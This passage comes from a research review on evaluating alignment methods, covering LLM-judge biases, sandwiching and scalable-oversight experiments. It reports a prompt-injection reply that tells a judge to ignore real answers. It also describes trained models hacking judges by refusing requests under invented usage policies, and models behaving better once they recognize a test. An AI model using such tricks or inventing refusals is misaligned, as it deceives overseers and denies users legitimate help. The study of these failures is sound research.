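Here $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has less and less effect. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability with $\Delta L$ set to zero on every prompt. For example, on a prompt of average difficulty with $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 1$, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 57 percent probability of winning, which the correction lowers to 38 percent.

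With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That is a good result for a leaderboard, but weaker support for comparing training methods, because the leaderboard's models differ by tens of points, while two preference losses applied to the same checkpoint often differ by one or two.

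### Style and answers without content

Even when a comparison controls for length, other features of an answer can sway a judge. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had model judges rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, as well as overall. For the average judge, style scores correlated with overall scores at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that rates an answer highly for other reasons may also give it a high style score.

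In a second, more convincing experiment, Feuer and colleagues changed one model's answers in a single respect and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Making an answer sarcastic is a larger change than altering one fact, because sarcasm affects every sentence. Even so, most developers would rather have a rude assistant than a wrong one, and the judge's scores imply the opposite preference.

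Judges can also be tricked into preferring a reply that doesn't answer the prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted fake models that gave the same reply to every prompt. Simple appeals for a high rating won less than 1 percent of the time. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt template did far better. It told the judge to ignore the real answers, then supplied two empty answers and a fake instruction that had asked for no output. Because the two empty answers were identical, the judge tended to pick the first, which was labeled as the cheating model's.

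This text, with an automatically optimized prefix, had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2. The length correction raised its win rate from 76.9 percent because the text was short. An ordinary training run would not produce such a text by accident, but reinforcement learning with a model judge searches for whatever the judge rewards, and it can find weaknesses that nobody was looking for.

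### Judges related to the training data

A judge may also favour models trained on data from itself or a closely related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* by fine-tuning copies of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other.

The leakage score measures how far the win rate a judge gives its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 percent. If the two students were equally good and the judges equally biased, each judge would have given its own student about 62 percent of the wins, so changing the judge would reverse the ranking.

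The bias depended on how close the relationship was, and on how the students learned:

| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| SFT, judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| SFT, a model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| SFT, judge from the same series as the writer | 8.9% |
| SFT, judge from an older series by the same developer | 2.8% |
| DPO, judge labelled the pairs | 5.2% |

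The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, and both of the large scores on Mistral involved Gemini. Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote the example answers for one arm, labelled the pairs for another and judged both. If the gap in leakage scores between SFT and DPO carries over to that setting, the judge gave a larger unearned advantage to SFT on GPT-4's answers than to AI feedback. That would weaken the finding that such SFT did as well as AI feedback. However, Li, Sun and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on only one student model and one pair of judges, and their DPO pairs contained none of the judges' own writing.

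### Rankings under a second judge

The obvious check is to repeat the evaluation with another judge. The results are mixed. Three recent studies found that it changed little:

| Study | Models ranked | Judges | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TutorCaseBench* (2026) | 11 | 3 | Rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 |
| *FinTrace* (2026) | 13 | 2 | Rank correlation of 0.989 |
| *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) | 12 | 4 | Concordance of 0.995 out of 1 |

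*FinTrace* also tested for judges favouring models from their own family and found no such bias. These results are good evidence that a new judge rarely makes large changes to the ranking of quite different models. But a rank correlation of 0.97 among 11 models still allows three pairs of adjacent models to swap places, and the models in a comparison of alignment methods are often ranked next to each other. *Omni-Persona* (2026) had more mixed results with 11 models, as its main ranking held up under other judges but a second ranking depended more on the judge.

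Changing the judge can also change the size of a gap without reversing it. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compared GRPO with a personalized version of it, using two judges and three judging prompts for each. The personalized version won more than half the time in every case. On one dataset, with the same prompt, its win rate was 50.1 percent under one judge, which is nearly a tie, and 56.0 percent under the other.

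The most serious failures occur when a judge has guided the training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its scores, and then used these smaller judges to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. When the smaller judge scored responses without reasoning first, the trained models' rewards kept rising while their gold-standard scores began to fall. But models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the gold-standard judge.

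The gold-standard judge's preference was hardly trustworthy either. The high-scoring models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and then add an assessment praising the refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training, which shows that two judges can agree because they have the same weakness. One such model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several frontier models.

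Such failures are easier to catch on tasks with known right answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics with a model judge as the reward, and the models learned to write ordinary wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Chat responses usually have no known right answer to check against, so someone has to read them to catch these failures.

### Refusals and the cost of safety

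The invented policies show how a refusal can earn a high score for general quality. Refusing helps even more on a test made up only of harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. This could explain part of RLAIF's lead over RLHF on harmlessness in Lee and colleagues' study.

Adding a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, reveals the cost. But two numbers per model may still leave the ranking unclear. Consider these invented results:

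| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% |
| B | 92% | 30% |
| A, with a fifth of its remaining answers randomly replaced by refusals | 92% | 24% |

B is safer than A but refuses six times as many harmless requests. A developer who wanted the last two points of safety would do better to replace some of A's answers with refusals at random. As the third row shows, this gives the same safety as B and refuses fewer harmless requests.

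A fair comparison needs several versions of each method, trained with different penalties or data mixtures, so that researchers can plot the refusal rate on harmful requests against the refusal rate on harmless ones. If one method refuses more harmful requests at every refusal rate on harmless requests, it is better on this test. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how cautious the developer wants the model to be. Refusal rates also don't capture all of the lost helpfulness, since a model can comply with a request but give a vague, useless answer.

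The same reasoning applies to other side effects. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, by plotting the AlpacaEval 2 win rate over the starting model against accuracy on ten tests of general ability. On a model with 360 million parameters, the winner depended on which checkpoint they chose:

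| Checkpoint chosen for | DPO win rate | DPO accuracy | MMPO win rate | MMPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest win rate | 71.8% | 35.0% | 67.5% | 36.5% |
| Highest accuracy | 57.1% | 36.6% | 66.5% | 36.6% |

DPO could reach the higher win rate only by giving up some general ability. On an 8B model it led on both measures at either checkpoint, so the trade-off depended on the starting model. Najafi and Fyshe averaged the verdicts of two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This reduces each judge's influence but also hides any disagreement between them.

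A judge's score can also exaggerate how much a method improved a model overall. When Feuer and colleagues applied DPO to a model trained on the Magpie dataset, its Arena-Hard score more than doubled, from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score rose by 5.0 points, and its world knowledge score fell by 1.8. Its instruction-following score rose by 1.9, which was within the margin of error. With two other SFT datasets, the gains in safety were under one point.

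### Models that recognize a test

A model that realizes it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. If all models did this equally often, their scores would look too good, but the ranking might still be correct. The ranking is less reliable if one training method makes models better at recognizing tests than another does.

Suppose two training methods produce models that each misbehave in 20 percent of the situations they take to be real, and never in those they recognize as tests. If the first model recognizes a fifth of the test scenarios and the second recognizes four fifths, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 16 percent and 4 percent. The second would look four times as safe, although both behave identically in use. Training on scenarios that resemble the test could plausibly make a model recognize more tests, and so could training it to reason at length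 about its situation.

In Kutasov and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate was a poor guide to its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. This may be partly because the model recognized that it was being tested. But training on similar stories could have had the same effect without the model realizing that any of them was a test.

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare methods only on transcripts without such remarks. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down, and if different transcripts are dropped for each method, the comparison no longer uses the same prompts for both. A more informative check would be to make the scenarios gradually more realistic and see whether the gap between the methods persists.

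### Wrongly measured baselines

A reported gain also depends on the model's score before training. The best-documented errors involving this baseline come from research on mathematical reasoning, not alignment, but the same mistake is possible in any comparison.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, some of which reported large gains from random rewards or a single training problem. They compared each paper's baseline, the untrained model's score, with scores from the model's developers or from standardized tests. In most of the papers the baseline was much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the correctly measured baseline. An unsuitable prompt format, temperature or method of extracting answers can lower a baseline. Training may then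 do little more than teach the model to cope with the test's format.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 49 percent on MATH500 and gained 21.4 points from training with random rewards and 28.8 from training with correct ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the same model, without that training, at 64.3 percent. Against that baseline, the gains would be about 6 and 14 points.

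This calculation compares scores from different test setups, though, and a better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. Settling the question would require testing both models in the same way, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers. Their analysis gives good reason to doubt the reported gains but does not show how large the true gains are.

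The same doubt affects some of the evidence on starting models. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured the pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B at 40.8 percent on MATH500 and at 57.5 percent after training with random rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same pretrained model at 64.6 percent, so the random rewards may have improved only its formatting. The model reached 71.0 percent with correct rewards, which is above both baselines.

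Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested many published reasoning models with a single software setup and settings chosen for each model. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. In the new tests, its three versions scored between 28.9 and 31.3 percent on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 28.7 percent for their starting model. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0 percent and also improved on other tests.

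The paper concludes that SFT gives more reliable gains than reinforcement learning. Its re-measured scores are useful, but some of SFT's advantage may come from a better teacher. The SFT models imitated reasoning written by stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, whereas the reinforcement learning models mostly learned from their own attempts.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even with a fair judge and a correct baseline, a small test can miss a real difference or turn luck into a lead. The probability that a test detects a difference of a given size is its power, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. If a judge compares two models directly and $w$ is the true win rate, the number of prompts needed is roughly

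$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(w-0.5)^2} = \frac{1.96}{(w-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 inside the brackets comes from a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. The 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin flip. Halving the lead quadruples the number of prompts needed.

Judge errors greatly increase the number of prompts a comparison needs. If the true win rate is $w$ and the judge is right with probability $a$, the measured win rate will average $aw + (1-a)(1-w)$. With $a = 0.7$, a true win rate of 60 percent is measured as $0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54$, or 54 percent. The lead over 50 percent shrinks to two fifths of its true size, so the test needs 6.25 times as many prompts.

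| True win rate | Prompts, perfect judge | Win rate reported by a 70%-accurate judge | Prompts, 70%-accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 | 54% | about 1,225 |
| 55% | about 780 | 52% | about 4,900 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 50.8% | about 30,600 |

Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts and a judge that was 70 percent accurate. With that setup, a method with a true win rate of 60 percent would show a statistically significant advantage only about one time in five.

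These figures assume that the prompts are independent draws from the requests that matter, that there are no ties, and that each prompt gets one verdict. They also assume that the judge's errors are random and equally likely to favour either model. If two models are equally good but the judge's preference for long answers gives one of them a 54 percent win rate, adding prompts only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,225 prompts, the model with longer answers would be rated significantly better about 80 percent of the time.

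Detecting a large effect takes far fewer prompts. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech*, a model trained with DPO had 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties in 24 comparisons with its starting model. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 83 percent, with a confidence interval from 71 to 94 percent. The interval is wide, but it is well above 50 percent.

Differences between preference losses are usually much smaller. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) presents its new method as the state of the art, with a win rate of 25.15 percent on AlpacaEval 2 against 24.60 for DPO. If each verdict were a plain win or loss, and the two models' results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of this gap would be about 1.5 points, and detecting a true gap of 0.55 points would take around 49,000 prompts. AlpacaEval 2 scores each comparison as a probability, which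 is less noisy, so the number needed is lower, but its 805 prompts are almost certainly too few. The new method's larger leads on harder prompts are better evidence for it.

### Training seeds and many methods

More prompts give a more precise comparison of two particular trained models. They don't show whether the methods would produce the same ranking if researchers trained the models again. Suppose that retraining with a new seed changes a method's score with a standard deviation of $s$, that each method gets $k$ training runs, and that all the runs face the same $n$ prompts. The standard error of the gap between two methods is then about

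$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{k} + \frac{v}{n}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the gap from prompt to prompt. Take $s = 2$ points, and enough prompts for the second term alone to give a standard error of 1.5 points. With one run per method, the total is 3.2 points. An unlimited supply of prompts would lower it only to 2.8, while five training runs per method would lower it to 2.0. To detect a two-point difference with 80 percent power would take about 16 runs of each method, even with unlimited prompts. A standard deviation of two points is only an illustration, but Li's two DPO runs at 3B differed by four.

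Evaluation scores also vary by chance, because most models sample their answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on AIME'24 could vary by up to 15 points when only the evaluation seed changed. (They describe spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but a test of 30 independent problems can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges.) Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for such small tests. *ReasonBENCH* also reports that variation between runs was often large enough to change the ranking of models and reasoning strategies. Repeating the evaluation averages out this noise, but the comparison still covers only one trained model per method.

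Testing many methods at once can also make chance differences look like real ones. If ten methods are equally good and each gets one noisy score, the best will on average be about three standard deviations above the worst. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) ranks ten preference methods by their average MT-Bench score across four models. Its two new methods score highest, at 9.18 and 9.10, and DPO ties for third at 9.05. All ten are within 0.40 points of each other. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.13 would be enough to produce that spread, and MT-Bench has only 80 questions.

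Ten methods give 45 pairs. Under the Bonferroni correction, each pair needs a p-value below about 0.0011. Keeping 80 percent power then takes about 2.1 times as many prompts per pair as a single comparison would, or roughly 420 for a true win rate of 60 percent and 10,500 for 52 percent.

A correction for multiple comparisons should include every comparison that could have produced the headline result. Najafi and Fyshe trained each method for five epochs with three values of $\beta$, which gives 15 checkpoints per method. Their table of peak win rates reports the best of these on AlpacaEval 2, so the same benchmark was used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. Both methods had the same number of checkpoints, so neither got an obvious advantage, but both peaks are probably a little too high. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation prompts would avoid this. When ranking methods,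 researchers can avoid the same problem by retraining the apparent winner and its closest rival with new seeds and comparing them on prompts that weren't used to select them.

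## Sandwiching tests: comparing methods where experts can check the result

More seeds and prompts make a comparison more precise, but they don't help if the judge can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Comparisons of alignment methods usually rely on the same kind of feedback they are meant to test. In Bai and colleagues' study, for example, crowdworkers chose the preferred answers for RLHF and also judged the finished assistants. If such workers tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, RLHF will teach the model to sound confident, and the judges will then rate it above a model that another method taught to give the right answer hesitantly.

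In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model could do better than one group of people but not as well as a group of experts. The less capable group has to get the model to do the task well without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end.

### The non-experts, the model and the experts

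*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a detailed experimental design. "Scalable oversight" means supervision that still works when a model has more knowledge than its supervisors. The paper illustrates the design with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. A group of people without medical training must get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book.

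The non-experts understand the goal and try to achieve it, but they lack some of the knowledge needed to do the task or check the model's work. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't reliably use it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on some good examples, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

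The non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced it works. The experts then compare it with a model trained under their own supervision. If it falls short, the researchers improve the technique and try again. They want a technique that works on the first attempt, because if a model outperformed every expert, nobody could tell its supervisors that they had failed. A technique that often produces a good model is therefore of limited use if people can't tell when it has produced a bad one.

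### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version of this design without retraining the model. Participants could only chat with it before choosing an answer themselves, so the experiment measured how well people answer questions with an assistant. The researchers also used the answer keys of two existing datasets in place of experts.

One dataset, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions, many from practice exams for students and professionals. The other, QuALITY, has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so they had to rely on the assistant. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Five people worked on each dataset, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it.

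| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant scored about ten points higher than the model under its best prompting method, and much higher than people alone. But they were overconfident. When the group's combined confidence was at the 99 percent maximum, its answers were right 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY.

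The human averages leave out one participant per dataset. These two people scored 84 and 89 percent without help, too high to count as non-experts on these questions. Excluding them fits the design, but it leaves only four people per dataset and makes it harder to see when the assistant fails to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor couldn't do. This probably had little effect on the scores, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

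Bowman and colleagues thought that participants did well partly because they cross-examined the model, for example by asking about each option separately. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an MMLU question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that some of the gain came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

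A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. With four options per question, people who knew 43 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57.2 percent. If they instead trusted the model on the rest, and it was right 57.2 percent of the time, they would score 75.6 percent, close to the actual 75.4. The match may be partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. But the calculation shows that people could gain this much without any skill at judging the model's answers. QuALITY is different, because participants could ask for a quotation and look for it in the story.

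### A sandwiching comparison of RLHF and constitutional training

None of the experiments in this section compares RLHF with constitutional training, but the design could be used for that. Suppose researchers want to know which method helps people without medical training produce a better source of advice about medicines. They could proceed as follows:

1. Start both arms from the same SFT model.
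2. Recruit 20 teams of people without medical training and assign ten at random to each method, with the same number of working hours for every team.
3. Have the RLHF teams choose between pairs of the model's answers. Have the constitutional teams write principles, try them on practice questions and revise them. A frozen copy of the starting model then uses the principles to label pairs of answers.
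4. Forbid both groups to consult doctors, medical texts or other models.
5. Train one model per team, using the same algorithm and training prompts throughout.
6. Have doctors score the models' answers to new questions, without knowing which model wrote them.

The labeller in the constitutional arm is a copy of the starting model, so a win for that arm couldn't come from a stronger teacher. This version leaves out the revised example answers used in full constitutional training, but the researchers could add them to test the whole method. Each method needs several teams because one team's principles may be better written than another's. Dhoot and colleagues' 12 constitutions, for example, produced models with quite different scores.

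The two arms would probably fail in different ways. Someone without medical training who compares two answers about combining ibuprofen with a blood thinner may not know which is right, and may choose the more confident one. The same person could write the principle "never play down a dangerous drug interaction" without being able to name one, and the model would apply it using its own medical knowledge. Constitutional training could therefore make use of knowledge that the supervisors lack. But if the model is wrong about a drug, it could repeat the mistake in every label that involves that drug.

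### The share of the gap recovered

To score such a test, researchers can use a measure from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, called performance gap recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak supervisors' own score on the task, $m$ is the score of the model they supervised, and $c$ is the ceiling, the score of the same model after training with correct labels. In the medical test, the ceiling would be the model's score after training under the doctors' supervision. A share of 0 means the model does no better than its supervisors, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with expert supervision.

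Suppose that people without medical training give acceptable advice 40 percent of the time when they answer by themselves, and that the trained models have these invented scores:

| | RLHF | Constitutional training |
|---|---|---|
| Score with non-expert supervisors | 58% | 66% |
| Score with expert supervisors | 68% | 84% |
| Share recovered, each method's own ceiling | 18/28 = 0.64 | 26/44 = 0.59 |
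| Share recovered, common ceiling of 84% | 18/44 = 0.41 | 26/44 = 0.59 |

When each method has its own ceiling, RLHF recovers the larger share, although it produces the worse model. The share recovered shows how much a method loses when non-experts replace experts, and RLHF loses less here partly because it achieves less with experts. A developer who wants the best model from non-expert supervisors should use a common ceiling, which ranks the methods in the same order as their raw scores.

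The share of the gap recovered also depends on where the gap starts. On MMLU, people with an assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment recovered 55 percent of the gap between people alone and the expert estimate, but 40 percent of the gap between the model's best score alone and that estimate. The share also becomes unreliable when the gap is small. A two-point error in the trained model's score changes the share by about 0.05 if the gap is 44 points, and by 0.2 if it is 10 points.

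### Weak models that train stronger ones

Burns and colleagues did train the models they were testing, but used small models as supervisors instead of people. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. To measure the performance ceiling, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

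The larger models almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 percent with an extra loss term that encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions even when they contradicted the labels. But on the preference data used for ChatGPT's reward models, the larger models usually recovered only about 10 percent.

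The ChatGPT result is the most relevant to RLHF, and it suggests that reward models may learn poorly from supervisors who are much less capable than the model. However, Burns and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with the reward model. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a less accurate reward model sometimes produced an equally good or better language model, so the gap between the resulting language models could be smaller than the reward models' accuracy suggests.

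A model that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap. When the supervisor was much weaker, the larger models often improved at first and then got worse as they began to copy its errors. Copying may be a bigger problem with human supervisors, because language models learn a lot about people from pretraining data and may predict human errors more easily than a small model's.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to improve on these methods for chat preferences, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97 percent.

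That is a large improvement, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. The score depended on the correct labels, so information from the "experts" guided the choice of method, which sandwiching is supposed to prevent. Two of the agents' methods also worked on mathematics, but only one of those worked on code. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

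### Tests that measure only the judge

Other studies have tested whether a weaker judge can recognize the right answer, without training anything on the judge's verdicts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of helping such a judge. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, one model argues for a randomly assigned answer while the judge questions it. Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which supervisors can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

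Weaker models acted as judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge answering alone is a harder baseline. Debate beat it for most judges when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge. On text tasks without a hidden article, debate improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5, made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, and reduced the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge.

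Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it had picked as correct. The judge accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on these verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. In debate, the judge was much better at detecting when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer.

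Judge accuracy can be a misleading measure, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out. Suppose a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, so is the judge, although the judge has checked nothing. They propose to measure how much more a model would gain by arguing for the truth:

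$$\text{agent score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after a model has argued for it. They come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes every argument assigns a probability of 1 in both runs, so the difference is zero.

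For their results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version without logarithms, which works out to twice the gap between the two probabilities. They tested it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.235 |
| Judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.229 |
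| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |

The third row is their stand-in for RLHF, and they conclude that debate gives a much better incentive for truthfulness. The measure suits comparisons of training methods because it concerns the reward a model would receive. But the gap between the two probabilities is only 7 to 10 percentage points wider for debate than for the stand-in, on one dataset with one judge. The models also argued for false answers because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be more persuasive.

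### Learning what a non-expert wants

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied the sandwiching roles to a task with no single right answer in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A user who knows little about software asks for a website, and a model has to write a detailed requirements document that matches what the user wants. Their system breaks the request into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". The alignment score is the share of the user's requirements that the finished document meets.

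With GPT-5 as the writer, the score rose from 0.503 after an ordinary conversation to 0.670 with the new system. The paper's headline gain of 54 percent comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 to 0.554. But Gemini scored 0.464 when it wrote the document with Google's coding tool and asked the user nothing, so the gain over that baseline is only 19 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model that asks the questions, but not the one that writes the document. Rewarding the first model for getting fewer "don't care" replies raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised the score to 0.559. Those added rewards use the expert's information during training, so only the smaller gain counts as a sandwiching result.

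| Study | Supervisor | What the researchers trained | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People | Nothing | Answer keys |
| Burns and colleagues | Small models | The stronger model | Dataset labels |
| Wen and colleagues | A small model | The stronger model | Dataset labels |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weaker models | Nothing | Answer keys |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | A weaker model | Nothing | Answer keys |
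| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly simulated users | The model that asks questions | Requirements based on real websites |

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that give more direct evidence on training. One, by Kenton and others (2026), found that training with debate reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) compared with standard RLAIF. The other found that reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the debate judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

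### Supervisors who trust the model too much

People may defer to a model they believe knows more than they do. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right. They scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after talking to the model. The model scored 75 percent by itself, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

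In a second experiment, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer. They scored 73 percent when GPT-4 also suggested what to look up and 74 percent when it didn't, again no better than the model's 75 percent. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers even when they were wrong.

These results are evidence against simple forms of human oversight, but not against sandwiching as a test. A comparison that relied on the participants' own judgment could have counted their growing confidence as a success, but checking their answers against the correct ones showed that it wasn't. The experiments also show that a sandwiching test needs the model's own score as a baseline, because without it the rise from 55 to 71 percent would look like good supervision.

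Showing people arguments for both answers may reduce the problem. It didn't significantly improve overall accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, but participants who saw both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

### Simulated non-experts

Most of the later tests used models as the non-experts, because models are cheap and researchers can repeat an experiment many times. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls, too many for a study with people. But models and people may respond differently to the same kind of help.

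Carro and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on scientific topics that few people know much about. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single consultant didn't help. When models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

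This is a good reason not to treat model judges as substitutes for people, though the comparison has limits. The two models already knew most of the answers, so they weren't non-experts in the way the people were. The reported percentages also fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, the human result of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Simulated users can also have more information than real ones. Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated user the full list of requirements and told it to act like a non-expert, but a real customer may not have thought about most of them. They also tried the system with one real non-expert on ten cases, and the alignment score again rose as the conversation went on. Checking a sample of simulated results against real people is a sensible compromise, but one person is too few to show whether a ranking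 of methods holds.

### Known answers and a shrinking supply of experts

Multiple-choice questions make sandwiching easy to score, but they leave out much of what alignment training is for. Bowman and colleagues also note that such questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect received some training for the task. Experts can still score open-ended work if they agree on a list of requirements beforehand, much as Zhou and colleagues did with websites. There may be no suitable experts for questions of value. No specialist can declare labellers' preferences wrong if the labellers have authority because they represent the public, as in one of Coyne's three roles.

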